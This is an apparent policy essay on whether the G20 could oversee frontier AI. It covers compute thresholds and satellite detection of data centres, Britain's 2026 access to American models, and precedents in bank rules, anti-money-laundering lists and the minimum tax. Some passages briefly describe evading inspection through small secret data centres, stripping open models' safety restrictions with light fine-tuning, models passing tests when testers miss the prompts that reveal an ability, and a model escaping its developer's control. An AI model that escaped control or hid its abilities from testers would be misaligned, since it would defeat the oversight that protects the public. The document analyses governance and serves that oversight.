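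Government bodies in the US and Britain already routinely test AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also supply versions with weaker safety restrictions, so that testers can see capabilities that the usual restrictions would hide. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and both bodies depend on developers' consent.

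### How many chips does a large training run need?

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. This is well below the 10<sup>15</sup> in the earlier example of a data centre, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the developer needs:

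10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chips

If each chip uses 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 40 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. An inspector with good satellite images should therefore find this site, even if nobody declared it.

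Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer could reach the same capability with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, using about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. The site's power demand would fall below 10 MW after about 15 months, even without better chips.

It is uncertain how fast methods improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that cost falls tenfold every two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models need to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That estimate was based on models from 2012 to 2023, so the current rate could be different. The table applies these rates to the example.

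| Compute needed for the same capability | Training compute after two years | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8,800 | 12 MW |
| Halves every 8 months | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Falls to a third every year | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Halves every 5 months | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1,000 | 1.5 MW |

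After two years, satellites could still find the site at the slow end of the range, but at the fast end it would use about as much power as a large office building.

Progress may also vary greatly between tasks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Prices depend on much besides training methods, so they cannot go into the table. But the wide range suggests that an average rate could be badly wrong for the particular ability that worries a regulator.

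All four rows fall below a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a developer could repeat a run that once needed a declaration without having to report it. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the run would also drop below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about two years and five weeks. A fixed threshold would still cover the newest models, because the compute used in frontier training runs has been doubling about every six months, according to Ansari. It would miss older capabilities as the compute needed to reproduce them fell below the threshold.

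Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If governments want to know about the most capable models, they could keep the threshold where it is or even raise it. Some researchers have advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. If governments want to prevent a specific danger, such as a model that can break into power grids, they would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more companies, universities and small data centres.

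Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because the amount of plutonium that a bomb needs does not shrink every year.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as compute needs fall, the first part of an agreement to fail is finding undeclared sites. Tracking new chips would still work however few a violator needed, because inspectors would follow each chip from the factory. But this would miss chips already sold. The 3,200 chips in the example are about 0.1% of the 3.36 million that Epoch AI could attribute neither to a large company nor to China. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers could use a small secret data centre to develop better methods.

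Even at declared sites, small errors add up as they do at a reprocessing plant. A company with a million chips running at the rate in the example would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year. A 1% uncertainty in its accounts would be larger than the whole 10<sup>26</sup> run. Inspectors would therefore need evidence about what particular chips were doing, as well as totals.

### Objections and replies

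The clearest difference from the nuclear case is that model weights can be copied, so a theft doesn't leave a gap in the stock as stolen plutonium does. Supporters of inspection reply that governments can act earlier, while the model is still in training, and can require developers to protect the weights. RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and in 2024 Belfield found no company that met the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Frontier models can take up terabytes, so a theft may be somewhat easier to notice than the theft of an ordinary document, but inspectors cannot bring back a copy once it has been taken.

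Many developers publish their models' weights. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people can run smaller ones on ordinary computers. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, explains that users can remove a model's safety restrictions with very little extra training, far below any compute threshold. Open models therefore seem to be a decisive objection to inspection, because inspectors would have no site to visit.

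Gomes nevertheless opposes simply restricting open models. He argues that countries without advanced chips depend on them, and that restrictions would push users towards foreign cloud companies and unsupervised copies. He proposes safeguards built into chips and an institution for AI similar to the IAEA, but accepts that older hardware would remain a problem during the transition. Inspectors could do more by testing models before release, while developers can still withhold them. That requires an agreement that includes the country where the developer works. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading open model in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chip exports, so an agreement without China would leave a large gap.

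Private ownership is a weaker objection. The IAEA makes agreements with states, but it also inspects company-owned nuclear plants, because governments pass laws requiring the owners to cooperate. Belfield thinks an AI regime could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Geographic concentration also helps. Gomes cites data showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Companies that rent out chips could report large customers, as banks report large transactions, but this would miss developers that own their data centres.

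Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks AI has too many users and uses to be inspected as nuclear material is. In October 2026 he told Lenta.ru that a comprehensive ban was practically impossible to verify, because developers work in secret and the technology spreads quickly into many other systems. He is probably right about a comprehensive ban, but Baker and colleagues would monitor only the largest concentrations of chips, not ordinary users or small developers.

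Civil uses complicate inspection even at large data centres. These are used much of the time to run models for customers, and inspectors would have to distinguish this work from training. The distinction is becoming less useful, because developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A rule about training would not cover that improvement, and extending it to running models would bring in nearly every cluster, since running a model takes relatively few chips.

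West Germany and Japan worried in the 1970s that inspections would expose their trade secrets, and AI companies would worry more. An inspector who saw a company's weights or training methods could carry away most of what makes it valuable. Confidential technical checks are supposed to solve this by giving inspectors a yes or no without showing them the data. For model tests, RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, consulted 39 experts and drew up a matrix that matches each type of access with the risks it creates, so that testers need not get more access than their test requires. Companies and governments would still fear the strictest inspections most because, as Ansari points out, stronger verification usually means less privacy.

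The most serious objection may be that there is no agreed measure of danger, a problem that better instruments would not solve. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could prove that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain mark on a test, without anyone knowing whether it was safe. Governments could reply that the IAEA's threshold for plutonium is also a disputed convention, though that convention rests on well-understood physics. They could also start with a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help, and use compute only to decide which models to test. Even then, a model might pass because the testers did not find the prompts that would reveal the ability, rather than because it was harmless.

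### Britain's access to American models

Britain's access to American AI models proved fragile in 2026. By agreement with American companies, its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests their models before release. In September, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them.

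Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model for testing. The US government had already imposed a broader restriction on foreign access on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide its most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign persons, according to the America First Policy Institute.

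On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted its block on the institute and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day.

The episode shows that a foreign government can test American models without a treaty, and that Washington valued this enough to restore access after stopping it. But the institute had no legal right to the models, and the White House could interrupt its work with a request to two companies. Like IAEA inspectors in a nuclear-weapon state, it sees only what the government allows. Britain is also one of America's closest allies. A G20 body would include China and Russia, so the United States would probably be much more reluctant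 to let the body's inspectors examine unreleased models.

Narayan said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

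## Has the G20 built effective oversight in other fields?

The strongest precedents for a G20 role in AI come from finance. For bank rules, money laundering and corporate tax, G20 leaders backed the work, specialists wrote common standards, and each government put them into national law. Officials then reviewed one another's countries, and in some cases banks and investors penalized countries that lagged behind. None of this required an inspectorate like the IAEA's. The results range from bank rules that most members have adopted, often late, to a tax agreement from which the United States has won an exemption for its companies.

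### Bank rules after the 2008 crisis

G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They could act quickly because they enlarged an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had set up in 1999. According to the FSB (2026), its members include financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and it consults about 70 others through regional groups. Under its charter, its decisions are not binding.

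The FSB coordinates financial reform, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote the bank rules. The committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, has existed since 1974. It published the first part of Basel III in 2010 and the last in 2017.

Basel III makes banks fund more of their lending with *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans need more of it. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million, the standard risk weight for these loans is 50%, and it must hold capital worth 7% of the weighted amount. It then needs:

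€100 million × 0.50 × 0.07 = €3.5 million

Large banks may calculate some risk weights with their own models. If this bank's model gave a weight of 20%, it would need only €1.4 million. The 2017 rules therefore prevent a bank's own models from reducing its total weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard result. If all the bank's loans were like these, this floor would raise the requirement to about €2.5 million.

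National supervisors and the Basel Committee both check whether the rules work. The supervisors examine banks and have legal powers to demand records and order changes. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) explains that since 2012 the committee has tracked whether members adopt each standard on time and how closely their national rules match the agreed text.

The committee publishes a grade for each member. In 2025, it found British rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", the second-highest of four grades, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In 2014, it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest. The EU disputed parts of the assessment and faced no penalty.

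Members have adopted most of the 2010 standards, though often well after the deadline. The 2017 standards were due in January 2023. By October 2025, the United States and Britain still had not put the last of them into effect, and the EU had postponed its rules on trading risks. The FSB also found gaps in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, India, Mexico and Türkiye. It expects full implementation of Basel III to come nearly 20 years after its start.

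Basel III was delayed even though G20 communiqués mentioned it 27 times between 2009 and 2024. In its latest annual report, the FSB (2026) acknowledged a slowdown across the G20's financial reforms and said it would study the causes next.

In the United States, domestic politics explains much of the delay. A 2023 plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that banks persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider. Critics also argued that the plan would make American banks less competitive with foreign rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*.

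Regulators never completed the 2023 plan. In March 2026, they proposed a package that would instead reduce capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8%, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The United States may therefore soon adopt the last part of Basel III with lower capital requirements for its largest banks than it has now.

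The FSB credits the reforms already in place with helping to prevent a more severe crisis in 2023, when several banks failed. The effect of Basel III that year can't be tested directly, but banks entered 2023 with far more capital than they had in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank, the best-known American failure, was exempt from some of the strictest US requirements. This exemption did not break the Basel agreement, because its standards are meant for internationally active banks.

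### Money laundering and the public lists

The G7 created the **Financial Action Task Force** (FATF) in 1989, mainly to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, governments added terrorist financing to its work. All 19 G20 countries belong, although the other members suspended Russia in 2023. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the FATF's 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions.

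FATF's peer review goes further than the Basel Committee's because it covers practice as well as law. A team of officials from other countries reads a country's laws, then visits to question ministries, police, prosecutors and banks. The team grades the country on each recommendation and on how well its system works in 11 areas, such as investigating launderers and confiscating their money. FATF's members discuss the report before it is published.

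A country that does badly usually has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees a plan with its government and puts it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. FATF puts the most serious cases on a blacklist and asks all countries to apply stricter checks or other countermeasures to them. In October 2025, the blacklist contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

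The G20 helped create the present system. At the Pittsburgh summit in 2009, G20 leaders asked FATF to publish a list of high-risk jurisdictions by February 2010, and it did. FATF had previously named 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative in an exercise that ended in 2006.

FATF cannot fine anyone. The lists work because banks elsewhere must take more care with customers and payments from a listed country, and some decide that the business is no longer worth the trouble. Researchers disagree about how much this costs:

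- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 developing and emerging economies between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.
- Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, examined payments between banks. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent no fewer, and the authors found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

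The two results are not directly comparable, since one measures the value of investment and lending and the other the number of payments. Both are also hard to interpret because countries are usually listed when their institutions are weak, which would deter some investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold tried to adjust for such differences, but 7.6% of GDP is a very large effect for a list with no formal penalty, so the figure is probably best treated as an upper estimate.

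There is better evidence that listing changes laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing as FATF requires. She attributes this partly to pressure from banks and investors.

G20 membership does not protect a country from the grey list. Türkiye was on it from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025, and both changed their laws and enforcement to get off it.

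The most powerful members have had less to fear from FATF. In 2016, FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for rules on identifying who really owns a company, but did not list the country. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, which suggests that the criticism had some effect, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but by late 2025 FATF had only suspended Russia's membership.

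A foreign bank can stop dealing with a small economy at little cost to itself, but it can hardly stop dealing in dollars.

### The 15% minimum tax

In 2013, G20 leaders backed an OECD plan to stop multinational companies from booking profits in low-tax countries where they do little business. Countries outside the G20 and OECD joined the talks in 2016. In October 2021, 136 jurisdictions, including the United States and China, agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

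The negotiators designed the tax so that countries could apply it without waiting for everyone else. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside an allowance for local staff and buildings, the company's home country can collect the missing 10%:

(0.15 − 0.05) × €100 million = €10 million

If the home country does not collect the money, other countries where the company operates can. A low-tax country therefore gains nothing by refusing to charge the 15%, because the revenue goes to other countries instead. Several low-tax countries, including Ireland, have introduced a tax to collect the money themselves.

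The Biden administration had pushed for the agreement, but Congress never enacted it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States and told the Treasury to prepare a response to countries that taxed American companies under it. Republicans in Congress then proposed higher taxes on investors from those countries. In June, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned corporate groups from the taxes that other countries could charge on profits earned outside their borders, and Congress dropped its proposal. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

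Many countries, including most EU members, Britain and Japan, still apply the minimum tax, and American companies still pay it to countries that charge it on profits earned within their borders. But the rule that made it pointless to stay out no longer applies to the United States, which has the most large multinationals. Gabriela Ramos, a former OECD chief of staff and G20 sherpa, writes in IPS Journal that the effort "unravelled" when Trump withdrew, which is a little too strong.

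Another part of the 2021 agreement would have let countries tax some of the profits of the largest companies, including American technology companies, wherever their customers live. This required a new treaty, which could not take effect without the United States and has stalled.

### What the successes had in common

Governments made the most progress where a crisis had hurt them all, national regulators already existed, officials had something to measure, and companies needed access to foreign markets. The table compares the three cases with frontier AI.

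| Condition | Bank rules | Money laundering | Minimum tax | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared crisis | The crash of 2008 | The drug trade, then the attacks of 2001 | Strained public budgets after 2008 | Serious incidents in 2026, but limited damage |
| Existing national regulators | Bank supervisors | Bank supervisors, police and prosecutors | Tax authorities | Only in some countries, often without legal powers over developers |
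| Something to measure | Capital and liquid assets | Laws and procedures, with judgements about results | Profits and tax paid | Compute and test results, but no agreed measure of danger |
| Need for foreign markets | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong for many companies, weaker for those with a large home market |

Ramos argues, based partly on FATF and the OECD's work on tax avoidance, that governments can build institutions quickly after a shock. In her experience, governments focused on the problem and on what a new body needed to do, rather than spending years negotiating long communiqués.

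The bank rules partly support her. The FSB found that members had best implemented the recommendations agreed soon after the crisis, and suggests that they may have been motivated by how recent it was. They have implemented the 2017 rules, which came nine years after the crisis, less well. If AI follows the same pattern, governments would have only a few years after a disaster to adopt strict standards, and would do better to have drafts ready beforehand.

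The July attack on Hugging Face was serious, but most people in G20 countries lost nothing from it. In the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, every G20 government had to deal with falling trade or scarce credit. A large cyberattack on banks could come closer to causing such widespread harm. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", according to *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026).

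One reply to Ramos is that governments moved quickly in 2009 because much of what they needed already existed. The Basel Committee was 35 years old, and its members had staff, legal powers and decades of practice in examining banks. Ramos accepts much of this. She writes that the committee works because its officials have roughly the same mandate, and that AI has no equivalent. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she says the existing ones cannot investigate or punish companies.

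In his August letter, Bailey also warned that many jurisdictions lack adequate protocols for developing, releasing and using frontier models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Guvernatorul Băncii Angliei avertizează*. Microsoft describes international governance as complementing national regulation and industry standards. On that view, a G20 standard for AI would have little to complement in countries where no agency could apply it.

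Finance itself is an exception, because bank supervisors can already ask how a bank uses AI. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026) reports that the FSB published draft guidance in June 2026 for financial companies that adopt AI, with a final version planned for later in the year as a "US G20 deliverable". The US presidency evidently accepts the FSB's work on AI, although it opposes new institutions for AI.

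This guidance is for companies that use AI, while the greatest concern is about those that develop it. Bailey has asked governments to support the safe release of frontier models, but the FSB itself is considering only steps "within its mandate and expertise". The FSB could probably help banks prepare for AI-driven attacks. However, it has no authority over OpenAI or DeepSeek, and neither do most of its members. The proposed Geotechnology Stability Board would have the same weakness.

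The gap between measuring a bank's capital and measuring an AI model's danger is smaller than it looks. A bank's capital ratio depends on risk weights that officials negotiated and on models that banks built themselves, which is why the Basel Committee added the output floor. FATF has even less to measure. Its reviewers cannot know how much money criminals launder, so they check laws and procedures and judge whether the authorities use them well.

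Governments could review one another's oversight of AI in a similar way, even before they agree on how to measure AI's dangers. Reviewers could ask whether a country requires developers to report serious incidents, whether someone independent tests new models, and whether the authorities have ever acted on the results. They would assess governments rather than models, so a good grade would not prove that a country's models were safe. FATF reviews have the same weakness, since a country can pass good laws and still attract money launderers.

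A country under review should not be able to block its own bad grade, but in the G20 it could, because decisions need every member's consent. Ramos points to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's monitoring group, which approves country assessments by "consensus minus one", so the reviewed country cannot block them. The group also allows for different legal traditions as long as the results are comparable. Similar flexibility might suit the G20, where the EU has a detailed AI law and the United States relies mostly on existing regulators.

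**Access to foreign markets.** An international bank needs foreign branches, foreign currency and the trust of other banks, so it has reason to want its home country's rules to meet the common standard. Some AI developers also depend on foreign customers, and several proposals would restrict market access as a penalty. But a developer can serve users abroad from data centres at home, and anyone can download an open model. American and Chinese companies also have very large home markets, so losing foreign ones would hurt them less.

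### Would a major power gain from weak rules?

Another reply to Ramos is that rivalry between states was less of an obstacle in these fields. No major power expected undercapitalised banks to give it a strategic advantage. A government that let its banks take excessive risks mainly endangered its own economy, so it had a reason to adopt the Basel rules whatever its rivals did. Some countries do gain business from money launderers and tax avoiders, but they are mostly small, and the large economies could jointly put pressure on them.

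The contrast with AI is real but incomplete, because governments also compete for banking business. Fear of foreign rivals was among the arguments against the American plan of 2023. If competition could help stall a bank rule that also protected the country adopting it, it could do more damage to a limit on AI, since many officials in Washington and Beijing regard AI as a source of military and economic power.

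Governments also have a common interest in overseeing AI, because a model that escapes its developer's control could harm the developer's own country first. Rules on containment and incident reporting resemble bank capital rules in that a government would have reason to want them even if others did not follow. Limits on model capability are much closer to the tax agreement, which the United States saw as costing its own companies and benefiting others. When its partners tried to apply that agreement to American companies, the United States threatened to retaliate, and they conceded within six months.

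## Does the G20 have the right members, or would another forum fit better?

The G7's finance ministers chose the G20's members in 1999 with currency crises in mind, so there is little reason to expect the list to suit AI. It includes the countries where companies train most frontier models, but it is weaker on the places that make AI chips and on some of the newer places that host them.

### Where frontier AI is

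Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Both countries belong to the G20.

Estimates of China's share of AI compute depend on what researchers count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the large computing clusters it knew about and put China's share at around 15% in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counted chips by owner and put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Because the methods differ, the lower figure doesn't prove that China's share fell. The 5% figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up roughly a third of China's compute, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

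All other members have far smaller shares. The EU has less than 5%, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, which uses older cluster data, and India has 1.6%, according to the Indian news site ABP Live. ABP Live also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States accounted for about 78% of the capacity added worldwide in the first half of 2026. If that continues, any inspection of data centres will depend even more on American participation and less on the other 20 members.

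The leading developers are similarly concentrated. American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, which reports figures from Stanford University. The same article counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China. Data centre counts are a poor guide to frontier AI, since Germany has more data centres than China but far less AI compute.

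| What frontier AI needs | Where it mostly is | Seat in the G20? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | United States, China | Yes |
| Installed compute | United States (72%), China (about 10%) | Yes |
| Chip design | United States | Yes |
| Factories for advanced chips | Taiwan, with some in South Korea | Taiwan no, South Korea yes |
| High-speed memory | South Korea, United States | Yes |
| The most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | Only through the EU |
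| Newer data-centre hubs | United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Malaysia | No |

Taiwan is the most serious gap in the G20's membership. A registry that follows each chip from the factory would have to begin at TSMC's plants in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not agree to its membership. A host could invite Taiwan as a guest without the other members' approval, but China would probably stay away from the meeting. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA either, but the agency still inspects its nuclear sites under older agreements that also involve the United States.

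The Netherlands has attended several G20 summits as a guest, but otherwise the EU represents it. This is awkward because the Dutch government, not the EU, decides whether ASML may export a particular machine. Israel, where Nvidia develops much of the equipment that connects its chips, is not a member either.

The United Arab Emirates and Singapore matter mainly as hosts of data centres. Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026) describes a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The first phase, expected this year, will have a capacity of 200 megawatts, about five times what the 29,000-chip training run in the earlier example would need. Singapore has more than 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, though much of it presumably does ordinary computing.

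If inspectors could visit only G20 countries, developers could train models elsewhere. Chinese customers already rent computing capacity in Malaysia, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). In November, the US government responded by requiring licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and to two G20 members, Indonesia and Brazil. The US could do this alone because the chips are American, but a G20 inspectorate would need Malaysia's permission to visit.

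Companies have no seat in the G20, although Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Hosts can invite companies to particular sessions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US presidency had included some in a G20 session on AI, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*. But the executives he mentioned came from manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and they spoke about how they used AI, as customers of the industry that an oversight body would supervise.

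The five companies' lack of a seat at the G20 may not be a defect, since the IAEA also deals with private nuclear plants through governments. But without a seat for them, the G20 could bind the companies only if the US government chose to do so.

### South Africa out, Poland in

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in December 2025 that the United States would not invite South Africa "during our presidency", as TRT World's *'We do not seek your approval'* reported. President Trump had already said South Africa would not be invited to the Miami summit, citing alleged abuses of white South Africans, which its government denies. He also accused the country of failing to hand over the G20 presidency properly. President Cyril Ramaphosa replied that South Africa was a full member and expected equal treatment.

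Poland took part instead, but its status is unclear. LatestLY's *US Holds First G20 Sherpa Meeting Without South Africa* reports that the US State Department called it the only "full guest participant" for the year, while Rubio welcomed it as a new member. Mereja's *AU G20 seat* found that the summit website lists Poland among 19 participating states and names 13 other countries as guests. The guests include no African country, but they do include the United Arab Emirates, so the host's discretion has filled one of the G20's gaps in AI, at least for this summit.

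South Africa's high commissioner in India, Anil Sooklal, objected in June that no single country may change the G20's makeup, according to *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026). Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, called the US decision to exclude South Africa "absolutely unlawful" and said he had raised it at a sherpa meeting in Washington in October. He also claimed that the BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, agreed in opposing it. His remarks appeared in *G20 Could Become Platform for Discussing AI Regulation*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites no joint BRICS text.

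Objections also came from outside the BRICS. Mereja quotes the head of the African Union Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, condemning South Africa's exclusion, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz saying that the country remains a member. In August, Kostina reported in Izvestia that most G20 countries opposed the exclusion and feared for the forum's legitimacy.

Yet every other member sent representatives to the first sherpa meeting. South Africa wanted governments to register their displeasure, according to Modern Ghana's *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban*, but had not asked them to stay away. It expects to return when Britain takes over the presidency.

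Agafonov's word "unlawful" is hard to justify because the G20 has no charter. His claim that the forum belongs equally to all its participants is easier to defend, but this equality is a convention, and it failed in 2026 when the host disagreed with it.

For AI oversight, losing South Africa matters less than losing the United States or China would, since few companies train frontier models in South Africa. But South Africa was one of only five G20 countries whose leaders signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September, so the exclusion removed one of the few members on record as wanting to explore an international institution. The precedent is a bigger problem, because an oversight body that took its membership from the G20's invitation list could lose a country for a year over a dispute unrelated to AI. The excluded government might reasonably stop sending incident reports, or refuse to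 admit inspectors whose instructions it had no part in writing. The IAEA's Statute, by contrast, sets out how countries get seats on its Board.

Britain could repair some of the damage by inviting South Africa back, but a lasting repair would need written membership rules, at least for the AI body.

### Can a club write rules for everyone else?

Even with South Africa present, the G20 leaves out half of the UN's 193 member states. Nineteen are G20 members in their own right, another 24 are represented through the EU and another 53 through the African Union, which leaves 97 with no representation. One of these is Barbados, whose prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained in November that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them.

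Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, describe the usual objections to such "club governance", which are that clubs shut people out, can harden into blocs, and may lead those outside to found rival organisations. They see China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation, with its emphasis on poorer countries, as a possible counterpart to the G7, and fear that two regimes could set separate standards.

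Outsiders can also ignore agreements they had no part in drafting. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) note in *Global AI governance* that some states have refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions for this reason and have asked for a UN process instead.

Supporters of clubs reply that fewer governments can agree faster, but this is probably true only when the members already want roughly the same thing. Roberts and colleagues think an agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, leaving legitimacy aside, because so few places can develop and regulate advanced AI. But they add that the three disagree about what to do. The G7 is smaller than the G20 and its members are much more alike, but they have also argued over which international instruments to develop.

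Alden and Chan think the G20 strikes the best balance because it brings together the G7, the BRICS and several middle powers, and its members both develop and buy AI. They credit it with advancing financial regulation after 2008 and adding momentum to the Paris climate agreement. They hoped the Johannesburg summit would produce a declaration on AI with detailed action plans, but the presidency's AI task force produced only a chair's statement. Their claim that only the G20 brings the competing blocs together is too strong, because the UN does so every day.

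A core group with a wider associate membership could partly answer both criticisms. G20 leaders created something similar in finance, the Financial Stability Board, which adds Singapore, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Hong Kong to the G20 countries and consults many more through regional groups. The Financial Action Task Force also works through regional bodies, and Taiwan belongs to the Asian one under the name "Chinese Taipei". An AI body set up by the G20 would not need to have the same membership as the G20.

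For AI, the core might be the countries with frontier developers, large data centres or essential chip suppliers. These countries would draft standards and accept the strictest checks. Associates would adopt a lighter version, report incidents and receive help with testing. Most associates have no frontier developer to inspect, so the lighter version would place little burden on them.

This would make agreement easier but would not fully settle whether the arrangement is legitimate. Associates would still be subject to standards that others wrote, and with money laundering standards, the pressure has fallen mostly on smaller economies. The core could offer associates some elected seats, as the IAEA's Board does, or a vote on any rule that applies to them. Either concession would add participants to the negotiation and lose some of the speed that justified having a core.

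### What the other forums offer

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create two AI bodies that are open to the whole world in different ways. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives expert advice, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others, but neither makes rules.

The Dialogue first met in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. He almost certainly did not mean this literally, since all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Even so, the Dialogue clearly reaches governments that no club does.

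The panel published a brief on 22 November about building countries' capacity to use and test AI. It reports that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Inspectors who test a model only in English could therefore miss failures in other languages. A G20 working group would have been less likely to look for these failures.

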